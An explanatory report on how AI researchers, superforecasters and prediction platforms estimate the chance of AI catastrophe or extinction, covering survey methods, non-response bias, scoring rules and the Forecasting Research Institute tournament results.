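# Expert and forecaster estimates of significant AI risk by 2040: how survey and platform figures are compared and combined

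## What the estimates measure and who makes them

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities that artificial intelligence will do serious harm to people, up to and including human extinction. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and users of prediction websites publish them, and their figures range from well under 1% to over 50%. People in the industry call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often don't specify the outcome or the date they have in mind.

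The numbers reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), publicly agreed, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The day after the resignation, the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, about that figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

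Newspapers then asked whether the number was right, and some misstated the period it covered. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" where Hubinger wrote "the next decade". The Irish Times put the wrong year in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Shendruk (2026) also gave the date as 2030 in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay meant to warn readers against such numbers. Hubinger's ten years had probably been confused with Coxon's "end of the decade", which came without a probability. If the risk ran at an even rate, a 10% chance over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

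None of these statements was an institution's forecast. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger spoke personally and later rated the risk from today's models as low. In another interview, covered in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton put "catastrophic harm" at 10–20% and called that a gut feeling. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which is a different event and has no number attached. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gave 0% for AI destroying the world by 2030. Huang disagrees with Hinton and Hubinger, and Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes his response to Hinton's figure: "Just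 because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." But the numbers alone don't show the disagreement, because someone could hold both figures by thinking the world safe until 2030 and in real danger by 2036.

### Two meanings of "risk by 2040"

An estimate of significant AI risk by 2040 can measure either the chance that AI does some specified damage before that year or the chance that informed people in 2040 still regard AI as seriously dangerous. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus covers roughly the second.

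AI could be considered a threat in 2040 without having done significant harm by then, just as most people still consider nuclear weapons a threat although they have killed nobody in war since 1945. It is also possible that an AI-driven accident does enormous damage in 2029 and engineers then fix the underlying problem so well that nobody is worried by 2040. A high estimate of threat is therefore weak evidence for a high estimate of harm. Nearly all published estimates concern harm, either by a given date or at any time, and the rest of this report mainly discusses harm.

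### How serious is "serious"

Hubinger's 10% was one of several similar figures in circulation that autumn, but they measured largely different things. AI Impacts, which surveys published AI researchers, had found a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises the answers, which date from December 2024. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 kinds of AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 10% for a disaster on the scale of a tenth of humanity, if AI progress is rapid.

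| Figure | Event | Deadline | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Hubinger, September 2026 |
| 10% (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers, December 2024 |
| More than 10% (mean), for each of 18 risks | For example over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | 2030 | MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel, late 2025 |
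| 10% (median) | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100, given rapid AI progress by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 |

These estimates are easy to confuse. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* set Hinton's 10% beside the MIT panel's 10% and introduced the panel as less alarming. The panel's figure is for an event at least several thousand times smaller, measured in deaths, but one that would come sooner. It also applies to each of 18 risks separately, so the chance that at least one of them turns out that badly could be a good deal higher than 10%.

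Four levels of harm recur across the studies. The lowest is an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050. The second level, used by the MIT panel, is a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The third is a catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The highest is extinction, which some studies define as fewer than 5,000 survivors and others combine in one question with disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

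The definitions on this scale do not form a strict order of severity. The two lower definitions have death thresholds that differ by a factor of 20,000 but share the same money threshold, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet both. At the top of the scale, a sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, so nobody can coherently think extinction of that kind is more likely than a catastrophe. Disempowerment, however, need not kill anyone. A researcher can therefore give 10% to "extinction or disempowerment" and 3% to a catastrophe without contradiction, and a comparison that treats both figures as p(doom) will show a disagreement that may not exist.

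The same people can give very different estimates for catastrophe and extinction, even with the same deadline. The Irish Times reports that in a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters (generalists chosen for a measured record of accuracy) put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 0.38%. The first figure is more than five times the second.

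Differences in wording do not seem to explain the whole spread. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the estimates vary so widely "because we are clueless". She contrasts, for example, the superforecasters' 2.1% with 30.5% from a group of nine forecasters. The 30.5% runs to 2200, a century later than the 2.1%, but it also concerns the death of most of humanity, which ought to make it lower. The longer deadline can therefore explain at most part of the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They find that definitions produce part of the disagreement about advanced AI, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

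### Who makes the estimates

Most of the figures come from four kinds of source. Surveys of researchers go to thousands of people who have published on AI, few of whom have a forecasting record that others can check. In tournaments, superforecasters and domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, answer the same questions and explain their answers. In standing panels, experts and forecasters answer new questions every few months, so changes over time can be tracked. Prediction platforms are websites that collect forecasts or bets from volunteers and traders and publish a running aggregate or a market price.

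A newer kind of estimate comes from AI systems instead of people. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

The choice of respondents can affect an estimate more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an evening event at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among researchers who answered the original question in 2023. Some of the difference may come from the altered wording and two years of AI progress, but the audience was also not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about extinction.

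### How to read a single figure

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20%, or one chance in five, is odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Odds and probability are nearly equal for small risks (1% is odds of 0.0101) but far apart for large ones (90% is odds of 9). Increases from 0.1% to 1% and from 50% to 50.9% both add 0.9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about ten and the second raises them by less than 4%. Some rules for pooling forecasts use odds because odds reflect this difference.

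Most published figures are averages of a group's answers, and the kind of average matters when a few people give very high answers. If five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer rises from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 22% and the median stays at 5%. If instead the middle answer rises from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean rises by one percentage point.

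Something like this happened in the AI Impacts surveys. Between the 2023 round and the one of December 2024 the median went from 5% to 10%, while the mean only went from 16.2% to 18.3%. A headline about worry doubling and a headline about worry barely moving would both have been accurate. Neither average conveys how far apart the researchers are: in the later round a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the quartiles in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

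The horizon is the date by which the event must happen to count. A later horizon can only raise a probability, since everything that happens by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median estimate of 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so a consistent estimate for 2040 would lie between those two figures.

That "assuming" makes these conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. The same experts' median for 2050 was 1% assuming slow progress. Using the 5% alone as the overall risk treats rapid progress as certain. An overall estimate has to weight each case by how likely it is. For example, if rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70% (leaving out everything in between), the total would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%.

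Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, and their details can change a forecast substantially. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the terms of a question on the prediction market Manifold about an AI incident that does $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold. At that rate, the 50 deaths that would meet the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's question equal $500 million, far less than the alternative threshold of $100 billion, so the death threshold is much easier to meet.

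Another market, *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, is one of the few with a 2040 deadline. Its terms exclude cases in which the AI was correctly following the orders of an authorised human, so it would resolve No if autonomous weapons following such orders killed 20 million people in a war. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents, however, named autonomous and AI-assisted military systems among the likelier causes of the smaller event they were forecasting.

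### Scoring and calibration

Once the outcome of an event is known, anyone can score the forecasts of it. The most common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the event does not happen, which is nearly perfect, and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does, which is nearly the worst possible.

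The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes a risk is 5% and says so expects a score of 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. Stating 0% or 10% would worsen that to 0.05. This works because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome. With the unsquared gap, the same person would expect 0.095 from stating 5% and 0.05 from stating 0%, and would do best to round a small risk down to nothing.

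However, the incentive to report one's true belief is weak for low probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and states 1% loses less than 0.0001 in expected score, although the two figures could imply quite different policies.

A single forecast of a one-off event cannot turn out right or wrong unless it was 0% or 100%. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty, so its occurrence does not make a 5% forecast wrong. If one person gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2040, another gives 10%, and humanity survives, the evidence favours the first forecast by only 1.1 to 1, because the two forecasts gave survival a 99% and a 90% chance. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to compare them. Harford makes the same complaint about the standard advice for good forecasting, which is to make a measurable claim, set a deadline and wait.

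Outsiders can check whether a set of forecasts is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If someone has given 5% to each of 200 separate events, about 10 should happen, and luck alone would seldom take the count below 4 or above 16. If 40 happen, events the forecaster gave a 5% chance have happened 20% of the time. Calibration is only part of skill, since saying 5% about all 200 gives no hint of which ten are likely to happen.

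Few forecasts of AI risk can be checked. Sarma and colleagues, who write about when human-level AI will arrive, name the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that extinction probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated model or method. Their objection is specific to extinction, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and considers it extremely valuable.

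Harford sees some promise in the lower levels of harm, because people can observe and count losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and these might offer some evidence about the larger risks. That depends on whether forecasters who are good at judging the risk of a $1 billion accident are also good at judging the risk of the end of humanity, which no set of resolved questions has yet tested.

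## Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures for AI researchers' views on extinction risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of its questions are about other topics, including when machines will be able to do particular jobs, how fast progress will be, and how worried people should be about more ordinary harms.

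### How the Expert Survey works

AI Impacts looks for the email addresses of researchers who published in a given year at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and writes to each of them individually. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 defence of the method, the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents received about $50 for roughly 15 minutes' work.

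The questionnaire is too long for one person, so each respondent gets a random selection of questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample, which is why the counts for individual questions are small. In 2023, people who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average, though some readers have taken the small counts as a sign that people refused to answer.

The extinction question has three versions with slightly different wording, and each respondent gets one. In 2023 about half got the general version, which asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This version has no deadline, and respondents can type in any number. Everyone also gets a separate question about the chance of extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as the example.

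The survey also asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The respondent numbers below are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates, which AI Impacts derives by fitting curves to individual answers, are from Portfolio.

| Round | Venues | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
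|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The expected date of HLMI changed most between 2022 and 2023, when AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six. Some of the change could therefore reflect different respondents rather than changed opinions, although AI Impacts found that the wider pool gave similar answers on extinction. The risk figures moved much less over those years. The median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, even though the expected date of HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. These results can be consistent because the risk question has no deadline, so a respondent can expect HLMI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

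### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies, or 8% of the addresses. AI Impacts' 2023 survey was much larger, although the organization describes this one on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

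The median of 10% and mean of 18.3% given earlier come from the general version of the extinction question. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the same figures, rounded. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%.

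The doubled median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to give round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a modest share of respondents change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts asked, so the rise to 51% was at most 13 percentage points.

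The mean rose by about two points between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which is close to what chance could produce. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to AI models, compares their answers with the researchers' from 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the 2023 mean is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way. If the 2024 answers were as spread out, the two means could differ by nearly two points by chance, depending on who replied.

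Public summaries often omit part of the survey question. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence with current methods, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". This leaves out disempowerment. The 10% is also not a forecast for 2040. The surveyed researchers gave HLMI only a 50% chance of existing by 2042, so much of the danger they had in mind may come after 2040.

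The respondents also disagreed on what to do about the risk. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### Who answers and who does not

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in December 2024 did not reply. If researchers who fear extinction are more likely than others to answer a survey about the future of AI, the published figures overstate how worried the field is. Critics also raised this concern about the 2023 round, when 15% replied. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter thought that this response rate did not seriously undermine the results, while another doubted that such a broad group could all be experts.

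AI Impacts has several answers to the non-response objection, all based on the 2023 round. The simplest is that very few people started the survey and then quit in annoyance at questions about doom, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. The 2024 numbers look similar, with 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents answering some version of the extinction question. Even if the other 91 would all have answered below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 51% to 48%.

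People might also have stayed away because they guessed the subject, although the invitation did not mention risk and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of them had probably left before reaching that page.

AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents reported having thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly everyone in the safety field should be in that group. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that safety researchers did not produce that figure.

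The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risk figures, so their lower response rate would make the published median too low.

Apart from that demographic comparison, these checks mostly compare respondents with other respondents. A researcher who thinks all talk about future AI is empty speculation has good reason to delete an email about "the future of AI progress", and would probably have given a very low number. Such people would be missing from both the group that had thought a lot about the subject and the group that had thought little, so the two groups' estimates could match and both be too high. Grace knows of a few people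 who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested they might be around 10% of non-respondents, which Grace thinks unlikely. If they were 10% of non-respondents in the 2024 round, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving an estimate of at least 10% would drop from 51% to about 46%.

If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, 51% of respondents would correspond to 34% of all the researchers on the list, or to 26% if they were three times as likely to reply. So the bias would have to be very large for only a small minority of researchers to hold this view. The median is far more sensitive to bias. With 51% of respondents at or above 10%, a reply rate of about 10.4% among these researchers and 10% among the rest would be enough to put the true median below 10%. AI Impacts argues for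 a median of at least 5%, and it made that argument about a round with a higher response rate. Some of the rise in the median from 5% to 10% could come from a change in who replied.

One reason Grace gives for running the survey is that people often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Non-response hardly affects the survey's use against that claim, because about 760 published researchers gave 10% or more in 2024, whatever the others think. It matters much more to anyone who wants to use 10% as the field's best estimate.

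Some respondents reject the extinction question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 round and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey asks about extinction without naming a mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider the risk a concern. Both could be right, since a survey can show that researchers are worried without showing that their estimates are well founded. The *FAQ* recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

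### Staff of the leading companies

The sample probably also includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts makes this point itself, explaining that these companies have published less and less at the six venues and that only people who publish there are invited. A higher response rate among those invited would not correct this.

It is hard to tell whether the omission raises or lowers the result. Some insiders give very high figures. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania reports some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts,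 those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and safety teams are over-represented.

Company researchers in general do not seem unusually alarmed. In the 2023 Expert Survey, respondents from industry gave a median of at least 5%, as did those from universities. In a 2024 survey by University College London, company researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But most company researchers don't work at the few frontier firms, so neither result shows how worried researchers at those firms are.

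### Asking people who work on AI safety

Who is invited to a survey can change its result far more than any plausible correction for non-response. In February 2026, attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

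In odds, the summit attendees' 25% is three times the researchers' 10%. The real gap may be wider, because the summit question covered only the period to 2100, while the Expert Survey's general question had no end date. That difference should have made the summit figure lower. However, the summit attendees answered 14 months later, after more AI progress. They also expected advanced AI sooner, with a median date of 2033 for an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

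The audience at the Harvard event gave a higher median, near 50%, which is nine times the researchers' estimate. That audience was clearly self-selected, but the safety leaders' estimates are harder to interpret. Their years of work on the subject are a reason to take them seriously. But many of them presumably chose that career because they already thought the danger was great, so a high median among them partly reflects who enters the field. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences didn't select themselves in that way, but many of them have hardly thought about the question.

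### Naming one main worry

The University College London survey seems to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 randomly chosen AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. In a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam concludes that the survey suggests they are not.

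The question can't support that conclusion because it covered only each researcher's greatest worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about something that is already happening. If every AI researcher felt this way, the survey would have recorded 0% for existential risk, while the Expert Survey's median would still have been 10%.

The 3.4% for existential risk also looks less small beside the other categories. Malicious use, the most common worry, came up in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% and disempowerment in 1.0%, and both overlap with what the Expert Survey asks about. These two categories and existential risk together cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into up to three categories.

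The Expert Survey shows that the two findings can hold for the same people. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while only 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Respondents who are optimistic overall can also give high estimates. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This fits well with the London survey, where 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

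Very few researchers named extinction as their main worry, though someone who was really convinced of a one-in-ten chance of it might be expected to. They may think of it as too distant or too far outside their control, or many of them may give a number when a survey asks for one and not otherwise think about it. The second explanation would fit the finding that respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. It would mean that many researchers aren't firmly committed to their estimates, though it wouldn't make the 10% wrong.

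O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the Expert Survey on more basic grounds, arguing that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first point is fair, because expertise in building AI is not the same as skill in forecasting its effects on the world. The second applies more to the headlines than to the data, since answers ranging from 0% to 70% show the researchers' division fairly clearly.

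The two teams also dispute each other's methods. AI Impacts gives the London survey a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. The lower figure matches the number of responses analysed, and the higher one matches the number of surveys started. The Expert Survey's 2024 round had a response rate of 8%, based on responses analysed. AI Impacts also criticises the London team for leaving out 20% of completed surveys, but the team excluded those people because they had not ticked the consent box. AI Impacts removed 23% of its own replies in 2024 because they came from people invited by mistake. The London team offered no payment and did not report a comparison with non-respondents. A reader who distrusts the 10% because of its low response rate has at least as much reason to distrust the 3.4%.

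### A smaller survey from October 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This was almost certainly a survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, stated that 39.2% of respondents wanted development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%. All participants had published or contributed to AI papers, and 43.7% came from Europe.

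When Cybernews asked for a probability, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI during this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In another result, 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These ratings shouldn't be read as probabilities, because "somewhat plausible" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

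The survey is too small to show whether the events of 2026 made researchers more worried, although its fieldwork came after Coxon's resignation and the arguments that followed. Even with a perfectly random sample, a share of about 40% based on 103 answers would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points. Neither Alliancy nor Playtech reports how many people Cybernews invited or how many deaths counted as a catastrophe. The Expert Survey's 51%, from December 2024, was for a different event, and only one of the three question versions behind it had a deadline, which was a hundred years. Concern could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same between the two surveys.

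## Tournaments that set experts against superforecasters

Respondents to the Expert Survey spent a few minutes on each question and weren't asked to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants time to think and to argue with each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022. This was the first large direct comparison of domain experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. Newspapers still quote its figures, although participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute has since asked newer panels similar questions.

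The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two totals, but the same write-up counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, so the expert medians for AI come from a small group.

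According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and made new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning.

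### Reciprocal scoring

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out another problem with extinction questions. Forecasters can collect a prize only if humanity survives, so ordinary scoring makes 0% the most profitable answer, whatever they believe.

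For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, a method set out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In its basic form, an organiser splits forecasters with good track records into separate groups. Everyone estimates the answer to a question that nobody can settle in time to score the forecasts, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The organiser then pays forecasters according to how close they came to the other group's median.

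Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can encourage accuracy, though the reason isn't obvious. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all name the same death toll. They could all lazily say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all reach 500 million by careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they can match her only by doing the work too.

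The paper also has a formal version. Anna has some evidence that points to a figure x. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the others' average, with weight π, which depends on the prize. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, both estimates equal x, and Anna simply reports x.

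That result fails if both groups share a bias. Suppose everyone's evidence is too high by b, and only Anna has noticed. Her estimate of the truth is x − b, but she expects the others to average x, so her best report is x − bα/(α + π). If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she corrects only a tenth of the error. Forecasters who haven't noticed the bias lose no prize money because of it. Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend recruiting people who are known to be well calibrated. But that reputation comes mostly from questions about the next year or two, and two groups can both do well on those while making the same mistake about 2100.

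Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar explains that the reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others. This removed the incentive for participants to move their own forecasts towards the crowd, but the score also didn't directly reward those forecasts, which are the ones people now quote.

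The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a June 2021 experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast covid cases, the weather, oil prices and similar quantities for the end of the month. They told some participants that their scores would depend on the real outcomes, and others that their scores would depend on how close they came to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. They told the rest that they would not be scored. On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes. All the questions resolved within four weeks, and participants could look up recent values. It is unknown whether the method also works for events without precedent.

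### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts from the tournament, as Hadshar gives them, with extinction counted as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
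| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it is 35 times as high, but both numbers are so small that the ratio deserves little weight. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and hardly anyone has practice distinguishing that from one in a hundred thousand.

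The superforecasters still considered AI an important risk. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice that of an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The gap may exist because the experts expected powerful AI sooner. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check, because participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high, so timing explains only a modest part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because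 the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

Some participants doubted that much of a debate had taken place. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several of their complaints. Damien Laird recalled that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were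 new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too many other questions to deal with. Even 50 hours spread over 59 questions is only about 50 minutes each, which lends his suspicion some support.

Another complaint was that forecasters had anchored on the past. In the institute's follow-up study, a sceptic arguing the other side's case described the sceptics as "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines".

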